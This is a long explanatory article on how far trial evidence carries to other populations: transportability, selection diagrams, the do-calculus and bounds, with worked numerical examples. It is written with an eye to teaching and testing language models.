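# Teaching and testing language models to reason about the scope of empirical evidence

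## What the scope of evidence means

The scope of a piece of evidence is the range of populations, settings, doses, outcomes and times for which it supports a conclusion. A drug trial in middle-aged hospital patients supports a conclusion about people like them, at the dose they took, over the months of follow-up. The trial's data may or may not be enough to show whether the drug would help eighty-year-olds living at home on half the dose.

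Doctors, regulators and policymakers have always faced such questions. The questions now also arise for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people ask them to summarize studies and to say what the results mean for a particular patient or town. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Transporting* that researchers used to treat the matter informally, in the discussion sections of their papers. Formal definitions and methods date mostly from the last two decades.

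### Trials and average effects

Each person has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it. The difference between them is the treatment's causal effect on that person. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each person, so they estimate an average effect instead. The average causal effect in a population is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did, or E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

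A simple comparison of people who took a drug with people who didn't will usually misestimate the drug's effect. Breen and Pan (2026), in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, split the error into two parts. The people who took the drug may have been healthier already, so they would have done better even without it. They may also gain more from the drug than the others would have. A randomized trial deals with both problems because chance determines who gets the treatment, so the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups.

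A study has internal validity when its estimate is unbiased for the population that its participants represent. External validity is the degree to which the causal conclusion holds outside the conditions studied. Randomization helps only with internal validity, because chance decides who gets the treatment but not who enters the study. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) give a deliberately extreme example in which a researcher working with an aid agency assigns aid to villages at random, but deliberately samples villages where the aid will have the largest positive effect. The estimate is sound for those villages, but anyone who uses it to plan a national program will be badly misled. They add that a correlational study of a representative sample can be just as misleading, so the example is not a reason to abandon randomization.

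### Who was studied, and who is to be treated

The study population is the group researchers gathered evidence from, and the target population is the group someone wants to apply it to. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of cancer trials, in which African Americans are widely underrepresented although they have a higher risk of many cancers. A physician whose patients include African Americans may be relying on a trial that enrolled none.

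That mismatch does harm only if the treatment works differently in the people the trial left out. An effect modifier is a characteristic that the size of a treatment's effect depends on. The review *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports an example from RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments. Among patients on mechanical ventilation, 29.3% of those who received the steroid dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who received usual care. Among patients without respiratory failure, the figures were 17.8% and 14%, so the drug showed no benefit. The need for breathing support is therefore an effect modifier, and a single average over all the patients would describe neither group well.

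A difference between populations distorts an average effect only if some characteristic modifies the effect and is more common in one population than in the other. This is why Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, argues that a representative sample is neither necessary nor sufficient for external validity. An unrepresentative sample may work well if the modifiers are known and measured. A sample that represents one country faithfully may still give a poor estimate of the effect in another.

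In an invented example, a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 65 and by 2 points in older people. In the drug's trial, 80% of participants were under 65. A health service wants to know how well the drug would work in its own population, only 30% of whom are under 65.

The average effect in any population is the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by the size of each subgroup. In the trial, this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, the figure a reader would find in the abstract. That figure describes the trial correctly, but the health service has a different mix of ages. Breen and Pan describe a similar case, in which a car manufacturer finds that a training program raises productivity less in older workers and wants to know what it would do in a second factory with a different age mix. The manufacturer can reweight the age-specific effects to match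 the second factory's age mix. This works only if those effects are the same in both factories, an assumption that Breen and Pan call crucial and untestable.

The example gives the effect in percentage points, and this choice matters because a characteristic can modify an effect on one scale but not on another. For example, if a drug prevents one in five deaths, it saves 10 patients in every 100 where 50 would have died, and one in every 100 where 5 would have died. The relative effect is the same in both groups, but the difference in risk is ten times larger in the sicker group. We therefore can't say whether an effect carries over until we specify which measure of the effect we mean.

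### Generalizability and transportability

Researchers have two words for extending a result beyond a study's participants, "generalizability" and "transportability", and for a long time they used them loosely. Webster-Clark and colleagues give the example of the Physicians' Health Study, a randomized trial of aspirin in male American doctors. In 1988 its investigators asked whether the benefit would also apply to physicians who had not taken part, and to American men who were not physicians, and they called both questions "generalizability". Researchers now use that word for extending a result to a larger population that includes the study's participants, such as all male American physicians. They use "transportability" for extending it to a different population, such as men who are not physicians. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*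 (2026), for instance, classes its problem as transportability because it extends a trial's results to a cohort sampled separately from the trial.

How much the distinction between generalizability and transportability matters is debatable, because the statistical tools for both are nearly the same. Breen and Pan regard generalizability as a special and usually easier case of transportability. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) hold that the two form a continuum in practice. Their framework, *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, which the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed, requires overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of person in the target population could also have been in the study.

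There is at least one practical consequence, though. Degtiar and Rose point out that researchers who carry results from teaching hospitals to community clinics cannot adjust for hospital type, because the trial contains no community clinics to give more weight to. The researchers have to assume that hospital type makes no further difference once they have accounted for the patients' other characteristics.

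### The dimensions of scope

Age mix is a difference in population, the kind of difference most of the statistical methods address, but studies and targets can also differ in other ways. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) distinguishes populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms, the processes through which a treatment produces its effect. Because a mechanism has to keep working across all the other differences, it is simpler to consider it under each of them than to list it separately. That leaves population, setting, dose or treatment version, outcome and time.

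Setting is what surrounds the people in a study, and it matters when the same person would respond differently somewhere else. Breen and Pan discuss experiments in which smaller classes improved pupils' performance. If a government cut class sizes across a whole country, parents might invest less in their children's education, and the gain would shrink even though the children were no different. Settings are also hard to learn about because a study often has fewer sites than there are site-level variables that change the effect, as Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) point out in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. For example, a trial in six cities cannot separate the effects of ten ways in which cities differ.

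The effect of dexamethasone also depends on the dose. A low dose, such as 6 mg, reduces deaths among COVID-19 patients with low blood oxygen. The RECOVERY investigators found that higher doses harmed these patients when they were not receiving ventilatory support. They ran a separate randomized comparison for patients who were receiving it, rather than extrapolating from either result, and reported it in *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

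A study may also measure something other than the outcome people care about, and its conclusion may not extend to that outcome. Breen and Pan describe how the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian studied hiring in Milwaukee in two ways. When employers read a short description of an applicant and said how likely they were to hire him, the applicant's race made no difference. When young men actually applied for jobs, 34% of white applicants without a criminal record got a callback, compared with 14% of Black applicants without one.

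A correct result can stop applying over time. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from COVID-19. The omicron variants that followed had a changed spike protein, and the antibodies neutralized them far less well in the laboratory. A World Health Organization panel then recommended strongly against the treatments, without any new trials. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and classifies it as a change in population, because the people now falling ill had a different virus. The dimensions have no sharp boundaries, and exactly where they are drawn matters little.

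More importantly, differences can combine to change a result. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment on foreign aid and social trust in Liberia in 2000. Its result might hold in a later year with the same measure of trust, and in the same year with another measure, but still fail when both the year and the measure change.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from these examples that a study never applies to anyone outside it. *Core GRADE 5* is part of the guidance for GRADE, a system that guideline writers use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. Guyatt and colleagues say that true differences in relative effect between kinds of patient are uncommon, so a difference in age or accompanying illnesses is typically no reason to rate evidence down. They worry somewhat more about differences in the intervention, and most about surrogate outcomes, such as bone density in place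 of fractures. They also criticize guideline panels that declare there is no evidence for a treatment in children when there are trials in adults to reason from. Their advice concerns relative effects, so it does not justify generalizing the 8.4 points. But it shows that readers can err by underreach, declining to apply a result where the evidence and the stated assumptions support it, as well as by overreach, applying it where they do not.

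### Three tasks for a language model

A model that handles evidence well has to do several different things, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at another.

A language model has to restate a study's scope faithfully. Models often overstate findings by dropping the scope, as when "In a trial whose participants were mostly under 65, the drug raised recovery by 8.4 points" becomes "The drug raises recovery by 8.4 points."

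The model has to judge whether the result applies elsewhere. For the health service, it should answer that the overall average does not apply as it stands, but that the age-specific effects may apply if a certain assumption holds, and it should name that assumption.

The model also has to compute the adjusted result by picking out the right quantities from the trial and the target population and combining them correctly. A model could do this arithmetic correctly when told to, yet still give the health service the unadjusted figure of 8.4 points because the question didn't indicate that an adjustment was needed. Another could give several caveats about age and then use the unadjusted figure anyway.

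How a model might acquire these skills depends on how developers train it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and habits of argument. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from people's preferences, from another model trained to predict those preferences, or from a program that checks the answer against a known correct one. A score from such a program is called a verifiable reward.

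The computing task suits a verifiable reward because a program can check a number. Judgment is harder to score, because the reply "this result does not apply" can be marked right or wrong only if somebody has written down the assumptions that determine whether it applies.

### Threats and licenses

Researchers don't usually write down the assumptions that justify carrying a result from one place to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that the standard literature consists mainly of "threats", explanations of what may go wrong in such a transfer, and rarely offers "licensing assumptions", formal conditions under which the transfer is legitimate.

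They give three reasons. Citing threats is safer because it makes a researcher look prudent, whereas proposing an assumption risks seeming to endorse it. An explicit assumption also attracts criticism because it helps readers think of ways it could fail. Researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Finally, a threat can be stated in plain English, but an assumption needs a formal language that can define populations and encode how they differ.

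For the invented drug, a threat would be that the trial's participants were younger than the target population, so the results may not generalize. This is true, but it gives the health service nothing to act on. A licensing assumption would be that, within each age group, the drug has the same effect in both populations. This could be false, perhaps because the older people in the target population are frailer than those who volunteered for the trial. But a critic can raise that objection and look for data on frailty, and anyone who accepts the assumption can estimate the drug's effect in the target population.

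Social scientists still seem to mention external validity more often than they discuss it in depth. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% mentioned external validity directly or indirectly, but only an exceptional few contained a dedicated discussion of it. If scientific writing in general looks like this, a model's training data will contain far more passing caveats than full arguments for how far a result applies. The survey did not test this inference about training data.

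Breen and Pan question whether licenses are attainable. They object that the graphical approach requires a complete model of the mechanisms that generate the data, and they doubt that social scientists can often supply one. This objection is strong for real studies but much weaker for test questions, because the question writer can stipulate the mechanisms.

### Causal diagrams and do(x)

Pearl and Bareinboim use causal diagrams as their formal language. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly influences the second. The diagram for the drug would have arrows from treatment to recovery and from age to recovery. Outside a trial, it would also have an arrow from age to treatment if older people seek treatment more often. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that there is no direct influence.

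The diagram represents a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation determines its variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors. The notation do(x) stands for an intervention that deletes the equation that normally determines the treatment, sets the treatment to the value x, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into the treatment.

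Everyday language often fails to distinguish P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)). P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone received x. If older people take a drug more often and recover less often, P(y | x) will make the drug look worse than it is. A randomized trial estimates P(y | do(x)) directly because the investigators choose at random who takes the drug, which replaces whatever determined it before.

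But it estimates that quantity for the study population, and the health service needs it for its own population. Pearl and Bareinboim write this second quantity as P\*(y | do(x)). The health service has no trial data for its population, only people's ages and perhaps some records of who took the drug and who recovered. An ordinary causal diagram doesn't show how to get from P to P\*, because it describes one population and has no symbol for where another might differ.

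## Selection diagrams and the formulas for carrying a result over

Pearl and Bareinboim add selection nodes, written S, to a causal diagram. Each node has an arrow to a variable whose mechanism or distribution may differ between the study population and the target population. The result is called a selection diagram. An analyst can use it to work out, before looking at any data, whether a trial's result carries over to the target population and which formula to use.

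### Drawing the diagram

The analyst starts with an ordinary causal diagram, like the one already described for the invented drug. The theory assumes that the two populations share it. The analyst then takes each variable in turn and asks whether it might get its value differently in the two populations. It receives a selection node if its equation might differ, or if the background factors in that equation might have a different distribution. In the drug's trial 80% of participants were under 65, and in the health service's population 30% are, so age gets a node:

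S → age → recovery ← treatment

By drawing no selection node into recovery, the analyst assumes that people of the same age on the same treatment have the same chance of recovering in both populations.

Omitting a node is therefore a stronger assumption than including one. A node means only that a mechanism may differ between the two populations, while omitting it assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who is unsure should add the node, but every added node makes a transfer harder to justify. If every variable has one, the analyst has not assumed that any mechanism is shared, and the trial can't help estimate the effect in the target population.

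Researchers can easily make such an assumption without noticing. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, imagine a randomized trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles, whose result the mayor of New York wants to use. Their diagram has a variable for bad luck, meaning that the bullet is in the chamber when the player pulls the trigger. Leaving this variable without a selection node assumes that revolvers in New York have as many chambers as those in Los Angeles.

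Pearl and Bareinboim prove that an analyst can ignore any selection node that points only to the treatment. For example, if people in the target population are keener to take the drug, the treatment variable gets a selection node. This difference doesn't matter, because randomization replaced the usual way of choosing a treatment in the trial, and do(x) replaces it in the target population.

### Reading independence from the arrows

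The next step is to find out which variables carry information about which others, using a criterion called d-separation. This criterion is applied to the paths between variables. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

In the drug's diagram, a path runs from S through age to recovery. Knowing which population a patient comes from helps us guess the patient's age, and so the chance of recovery, but it doesn't help if we already know the age. Conditioning on age, which means comparing only people of the same age, therefore blocks the path. Conditioning on the middle variable also blocks a path when that variable is a common cause of the other two.

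A variable with two arrows pointing into it along a path is a collider, and it behaves in the opposite way. It blocks the path until someone conditions on it or on one of its effects. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Knowing the first result doesn't help us predict the second. But if a witness reports that at least one coin came up tails, and we then see that the first is heads, we know that the second is tails.

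A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. The two variables are then independent given the set in every distribution the diagram can generate.

### The do-calculus and the test for a sufficient set

The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies when a certain d-separation holds in a copy of the diagram with some arrows deleted.

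- Rule 1 removes an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X.
- Rule 2 turns an action into an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3 removes an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and then the arrows into those Z variables that are not ancestors of any variable in W.

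Researchers mostly use these rules to eliminate do(x), so that they can estimate an effect without an experiment. In transport, an experiment exists, but only in the study population. The analyst writes the target effect as P(y | do(x), s\*), where s\* marks the target population, and rewrites it until no term contains both do and S. The analyst can then estimate the terms with do from the trial and the terms with S from observational data on the target population. If no sequence of rules can separate do from S, no formula exists without further assumptions.

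Many problems need little more than a single application of Rule 1. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set Z "S-admissible" if Z and X together d-separate Y from all the selection nodes after we delete the arrows into X. Given such a set, Rule 1 removes s\*, which gives P\*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z). This means that people with the same value of Z respond to X in the same way in both populations.

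### Populations that differ in age

In Pearl and Bareinboim's opening example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Age is S-admissible, just as it is for the invented drug, so the age-specific results carry over, and only their weights have to change:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second is the age distribution of the target population. The health service can apply the formula to treated and untreated people and subtract one result from the other. Since the weights are the same for both, this amounts to averaging the age-specific effects:

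0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points

The drug's benefit in the health service's population should therefore be about half the 8.4 points reported in the abstract. The health service needs only people's ages from its own population to work this out.

Pearl (2015) notes in *Generalizing Experimental Findings* that demographers were already reweighting death rates by age in the eighteenth century. The selection diagram adds a condition for when reweighting is correct, and a difference between the populations in the chosen variable is not enough to meet it.

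The earlier objection, that older people in the target population may be frailer, adds a second path to the diagram, S → frailty → recovery. Age doesn't block that path, so age alone is no longer S-admissible and the 4.4-point figure is no longer justified. Age and frailty together are S-admissible, but to adjust for both, the health service would need the trial's results broken down by age and frailty, and data on how frail its own population is at each age.

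### Populations that differ in a proxy

Now suppose nobody recorded age. Pearl and Bareinboim replace it with language skill, which affects neither the treatment nor the outcome but is correlated with age. The two cities differ in language skill, and the analyst has the trial's results for each skill level. Reweighting by skill in the same way may give the wrong answer.

Suppose the drug's trial takes place in a region where 80% of older people and 5% of people under 65 speak an old regional language. Of every 100 participants, 20 speak it, 16 of them older and 4 younger. The average effect among speakers is (16 × 2 + 4 × 10) / 20 = 3.6 points. The other 80 participants are nearly all younger, and their average effect is 9.6 points. Language would look like a strong effect modifier to an analyst who didn't know the participants' ages.

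The target is a second region with the same age mix, where schools have taught the language for decades. There, 55% of people under 65 speak it, as do 60% of people overall. Reweighting by language gives 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 9.6 = 6 points. But the ages are the same as in the trial and the language has no influence on recovery, so the true effect is still 8.4 points, and the trial result would have been correct without the adjustment.

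The selection diagram makes the reason visible:

S → language ← age → recovery

Language is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked as long as nobody conditions on language. The empty set is S-admissible, and the effect carries over unchanged:

P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Conditioning on language opens the path. In the trial region, 16 in 20 speakers are old, while in the second region 44 in 60 are young. Because the speakers differ in age, the 3.6 points measured in one group don't apply to the other.

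The health service's population could show almost the same difference in language for another reason. Suppose people there speak the language at the trial region's rates, 80% of the old and 5% of the young, but only 30% of the population is under 65. Then 57.5% speak it, close to the 60% in the region with the schools. The true effect is now 4.4 points. Using the trial's figure unchanged gives 8.4, and reweighting by language gives 6.15, which is closer but still too high. Since the selection node now points to age, and nobody measured age, no set of measured variables passes the test.

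The same observed difference can call for different corrections, depending on what caused it. In Pearl's example, two cities differ in reading ability, and an adjustment is needed if the gap reflects age but not if it reflects educational programs. More data on the measured variables wouldn't settle which cause is responsible. Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity and Transportability* (2011) gives two selection diagrams that are statistically indistinguishable in both populations, although only one allows the effect to be carried over. A language model that had learned to reweight whenever two populations differ would get the age problem right but would wrongly answer 6 points for the region with the schools.

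### Populations that differ in how a marker responds

In Pearl and Bareinboim's remaining case, the treatment changes a marker that affects the outcome, as when a drug changes cholesterol and cholesterol affects heart disease. The treatment may also affect the outcome directly. The populations differ in how strongly the marker responds to the treatment, so the selection node points to the marker. The two populations may be different places, or the same place before and after conditions change.

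Suppose that in a trial the marker falls to a healthy level in 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. Among treated patients, 80% recover if the marker has fallen and 50% if it has not. Among untreated patients, the figures are 70% and 40%. Overall, 71% of treated and 46% of untreated patients recover, an effect of 25 points. The drug is weaker in the target population, where the marker falls in only 40% of people who take it and still in 20% of people who don't.

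The formula for this case uses a separate set of weights for each treatment:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

For treated people this gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%, and for untreated people 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%, so the effect in the target population is 16 points. The formula for age would have weighted both groups by P\*(z). The recovery rate is 10 points higher for treated patients at either level of the marker, so that formula would give an effect of 10 points whatever the weights were. It would leave out all of the drug's benefit from lowering the marker.

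The derivation starts from the law of total probability, which gives the target effect as the sum over z of P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x)). If the marker is S-admissible, the trial's P(y | do(x), z) can replace the first factor. If the treatment and the marker have no unmeasured common cause, Rule 2 turns the second factor into P\*(z | x), which can be estimated from observational data on the target population.

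The populations must therefore differ only in the marker's response to treatment, not in a hidden confounder. The marker and the outcome also can't share an unmeasured cause, because the marker would then be a collider between that cause and S. Treatment and outcome may share an unmeasured cause, as they do when sicker patients are more likely to take the drug. If treatment and marker share one too, Pearl and Bareinboim suggest a second randomized experiment in the target population to estimate P\*(z | do(x)) directly, measuring only the drug's effect on the marker.

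*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) prints the trial term of the marker formula as P(y | z, x), which equals P(y | do(x), z) only if treatment and outcome have no hidden common cause. Anyone copying these formulas into an answer key should therefore use the 2014 version.

Many statisticians would hesitate to adjust for a marker because the treatment affects it. The condition they usually rely on, S-ignorability, requires the outcome a person would have under treatment x to be independent of S, given the person's actual value of Z. For variables that precede treatment, this is the same as S-admissibility. Pearl gives an example where the two conditions differ, in which schooling and job training build skill, and skill alone determines salary. Among people assigned x years of schooling who reached a given skill level, knowing their training does not help predict their salary, so skill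 is S-admissible. S-ignorability instead concerns what people who have that skill level now would have earned with x years of schooling. Their skill, and hence their salary, would then have depended on their training, so S-ignorability fails, and an analyst who insists on it will miss the marker formula.

### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

Everything so far depends on having a selection diagram. Breen and Pan doubt that social scientists can often supply one. Pearl and Bareinboim partly agree, writing that knowing where two populations differ is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of either one. But they argue that any attempt to justify a transfer needs this knowledge, and that a diagram at least makes the assumptions explicit, so other researchers can dispute them one at a time.

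A researcher who works without a diagram still makes assumptions. Anyone who assumes that people with the same measured characteristics will respond alike in both places has assumed S-admissibility without asking where the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2019), in *Note on "Generalizability of Study Results"*, warn that a researcher who can judge the more familiar assumption of no confounding within a study is not necessarily qualified to judge S-admissibility, which also involves the sources of difference between the populations.

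But an explicit assumption can still be false. Someone who doesn't suspect that language is a proxy for age could draw a clear diagram with language as the modifier and arrive at 6.15 points. The diagram would help only if a colleague saw it and asked why speaking a language should change how a drug works.

The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers a different approach, hierarchical modeling, which he defended against Bareinboim in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012). In a hierarchical model, the estimate for each population draws on data from the others, and draws on them more when effects vary less between populations. Gelman thinks results from one population can always inform an estimate for a related one, so the question is how much weight to give them. He is not much concerned with guarantees of unbiasedness. Bareinboim challenged users of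 hierarchical models to show, on the reading-ability example, how they would tell a transportable effect from a non-transportable one. Gelman replied that he finds live applications more convincing than toy examples.

Gelman's approach is attractive when there are many studies, because the analyst can use them to estimate how much the effect varies. With one trial and one target population, there is almost no data for estimating that variation, so the answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about it beforehand. Borrowing strength also doesn't show whether the language gap comes from age or from schools.

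The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt has complained that selection diagrams leave out knowledge people do have, and he illustrates this with the Russian roulette example. In the imagined trial, 17.5% of players die, against 1% of non-players, while New York's death rate without the game is 5%. Health differs between the cities, so in the simplest diagram a selection node points directly at death, and the trial result can't be carried over to New York. Yet the answer seems obvious. The game kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived, so 5% + 95% × 1/6 = 20.8% of players in New York should die.

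Cinelli and Pearl accept the answer and show that it relies on two assumptions, that bad luck and poor health occur independently and that a person dies if either occurs. Arrows alone can't express the second assumption, but an analyst can add it to the equations behind the diagram, and the 20.8% then follows. A selection diagram rules out a transfer only relative to the assumptions that the analyst has put in.

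### Searching for a sufficient set without a diagram

If the diagram is unknown, data can sometimes do part of its work. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, start from a trial in one population and ordinary health records from another, with the same variables measured in both. They look for a set of covariates that is S-admissible and that also removes all confounding from the records. For such a set Z, the trial and the records must agree:

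P(y | do(x), z) in the trial = P(y | x, z) in the target population's records

Their method tests for this agreement. It calculates how probable the trial's outcomes are if the records predict them and how probable they are if the records are irrelevant, then uses the two to calculate the probability that the set of covariates is valid. The search adds or drops one covariate at a time. It considers only variables in the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest group that makes all other variables uninformative about the outcome. This is enough because Lelova and colleagues prove that if any valid set exists, one exists within the boundary. The method returns an estimate only if the best set has a probability above one half.

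This method replaces the diagram with other assumptions, mainly that errors don't cancel. If confounding in the records distorted the effect by exactly as much as the difference between the populations does, the records and the trial would agree and both would be wrong. The method can also miss a legitimate transfer. If sicker people in the health service's population were more likely to take the invented drug, and nobody had recorded how sick they were, the records would disagree with the trial and the method would return nothing. Reweighting the trial by age would still give the correct 4.4 points.

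In simulations with 5,000 patient records and between 50 and 300 trial participants, the method identified the valid set accurately, and its accuracy improved as the trial grew. Lelova and colleagues then altered data from a real marketing experiment so that no valid set existed. When the distortion was concentrated in a subgroup of about 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of covariates in all 20 runs, even with only 50 people in the trial. With a subgroup of about 15%, it did so in 5 of 20 runs with 50 people and 10 of 20 with 1,000. A competing test, set to a strict tolerance, detected the smaller subgroup in all 20 runs with 1,000 people, but it produced many false positives in the simulations. The method has not yet been tested on a real clinical transfer, where doctors may need to know about a small group of patients who respond differently.

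## When a result cannot be carried over

The search method of Lelova and colleagues can return nothing even when a correct formula exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is no formula. Proving that takes a separate argument. For some problems no formula exists, and larger samples of the same kinds of data would not help.

### Two models that fit the same data

An effect is transportable if the selection diagram and the available data determine its value in the target population. The available data are experiments and records from the study population, but only records from the target population. To prove that an effect is not transportable, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) constructs two causal models that fit the diagram and produce the same available data but give different effects in the target population.

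A small example has a treatment X, an outcome Y and a hidden fair coin U for each person, which lands heads (1) or tails (0). In both populations, the coin determines who takes the treatment, so X = U. In the study population, the treatment alone determines who recovers, so Y = X. Recovery may work differently in the target population, where it may depend on the coin. The selection diagram therefore has an arrow from X to Y, arrows from U to both, and a selection node pointing to Y.

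Two models of the target population fit this diagram:

- In the drug model, Y = X, as in the study population.
- In the coin model, Y = U, and the treatment does nothing.

Both models predict the same records for the target population, because X and U are always equal when the coin decides who is treated. Half of the people take the treatment and recover, and the other half do neither. The models also predict the same result for every experiment in the study population, where they are identical. But if everyone in the target population had to take the treatment, X would be 1 for all of them, while the coin would still land heads for only half. P\*(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is therefore 1 in the drug model and 0.5 in the coin model.

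The example still works when X and U sometimes differ. This matters because Bareinboim and Pearl require every combination of values to have some chance of occurring, and a noisier version meets this requirement. Suppose that in both populations X matches the coin for a random 90% of people, and that in the study population Y matches X for a random 90%. In the target population, the drug model keeps that rule and the coin model still sets Y = U. Under either model, X and Y agree for 90% of people in the target's records, and all four combinations occur. Yet the probability of recovery under compulsory treatment is 0.9 in the drug model and 0.5 in the coin model.

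Telling the models apart requires a new kind of information, such as a trial in the target population, a record of how the coin landed, or a further assumption. In the drug model, the study's result holds exactly in the target population. "Not transportable" therefore means that the data and the diagram aren't enough to determine whether the effect is different there, not that it is different.

### An algorithm that decides every case

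Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm, sID, that either finds a transport formula or shows that none exists. Its inputs are a selection diagram, a treatment and an outcome, the distribution of the variables in the target population's records, and the results of experiments in the study population.

The algorithm first drops every variable that doesn't directly or indirectly affect the outcome. It then sets the treatment aside and sorts the remaining variables into clusters, with two variables in the same cluster if a hidden common cause, or a chain of them, connects them. The target effect is a product with one factor for each cluster, summed over the variables other than the treatment and the outcome. Each factor is the distribution that a cluster's variables would have if an intervention fixed all variables outside the cluster.

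The algorithm can either compute a factor from the target population's records or take it from the study population's experiments. The first is the ordinary problem of estimating an effect without an experiment. The second is possible only if no selection node affects the factor.

The earlier marker formula combines one factor of each kind. The first, how the marker responds to the drug, comes from the target's records, and the second, how recovery depends on the drug and the marker, comes from the trial.

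The coin example has only one factor to estimate, the response of Y to X. It can't be estimated from the target's records because the coin influences both variables, or from the trial because a selection node points to Y. Removing either obstacle would make the effect transportable. The same problem can arise earlier in the causal chain. If a hidden cause affects both the drug and the marker, and the populations differ in how the marker responds, there is no transport formula even though no selection node points to recovery.

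Some formulas are much more elaborate than reweighting by age. For a problem in which the populations differ in two mechanisms, Bareinboim and Pearl give this one:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P\*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P\*(t)

The terms containing *do* come from the trial, and those marked with an asterisk come from the target's records. An analyst who tried only simple reweighting might wrongly conclude that this effect cannot be carried over.

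When the algorithm fails, it returns the part of the diagram responsible, which Bareinboim and Pearl call an s-hedge. They prove that two models like those in the coin example can be constructed for any s-hedge. The algorithm is therefore complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. It is also sound, meaning every formula it returns is correct. Pearl and Bareinboim's previous procedure was sound but not complete, so its failure to find a formula didn't prove that none existed. The do-calculus is also complete for these problems, so if no sequence of its rules produces a formula, none exists.

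Completeness is useful for writing test questions because it makes "cannot be determined" a provably correct answer. But completeness is relative to the diagram. If the analyst wrongly leaves out a selection node, the algorithm may return a formula that is wrong for the real populations. And as the Russian roulette example showed, an added assumption about the equations can make an effect computable even though the algorithm rejects it.

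### Several sources and partial experiments

A second study can supply a factor that the first one can't. Suppose that, in the marker example, a hidden cause links the drug and the marker, so the target's records can no longer be used to estimate how the marker responds to the drug. The first trial still shows how recovery depends on the drug and the marker. A trial in a third population might show the marker falling in 40% of treated and 20% of untreated people. If the marker responds the same way in the target, these figures can be used there, even if recovery depends on the drug and the marker differently in the third population. Combining the two trials gives an estimate of 16 points, as before, which neither trial could have produced alone.

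Bareinboim and Pearl extended their theory to several sources in this way. They also extended it to partial experiments, because sID assumes that researchers can run any experiment in the study population, including one that sets the marker directly. In practice, researchers may have randomized only a diet or only a drug, and some formulas then include a term that nobody has measured.

Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use a mixture of trials and records from other places to help choose among treatments in a new one. Their method estimates a treatment's expected result where it can and otherwise calculates limits on it, and this information guides which treatments to try. They illustrate the danger of simply copying the best choice with a drug whose effect depends on an unmeasured trait, such as diet. In Houston, where 40% of people have the trait,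 60% do well on the drug and 40% without it. In Boston, where 70% have the trait, only 30% do well on the drug. (The equations they print don't give these figures, but the figures follow if the drug helps everyone without the trait and harms everyone with it. In that case 70% of Bostonians would do well without the drug.)

### Bounds

Even when there is no formula, the data may rule out some values. In the coin example, half of the target population takes the treatment, and all of them recover. They would also recover if treatment were compulsory, so at least 50% of the population would recover in that case. We can't tell from the records how the others would respond to treatment, so the figure could be as high as 100%. By the same reasoning, between 0% and 50% would recover if nobody took the treatment. The effect is therefore between 0 and 100 percentage points, which excludes harm on average.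 The coin model and the drug model give the two extremes, so no method can narrow the range without more information.

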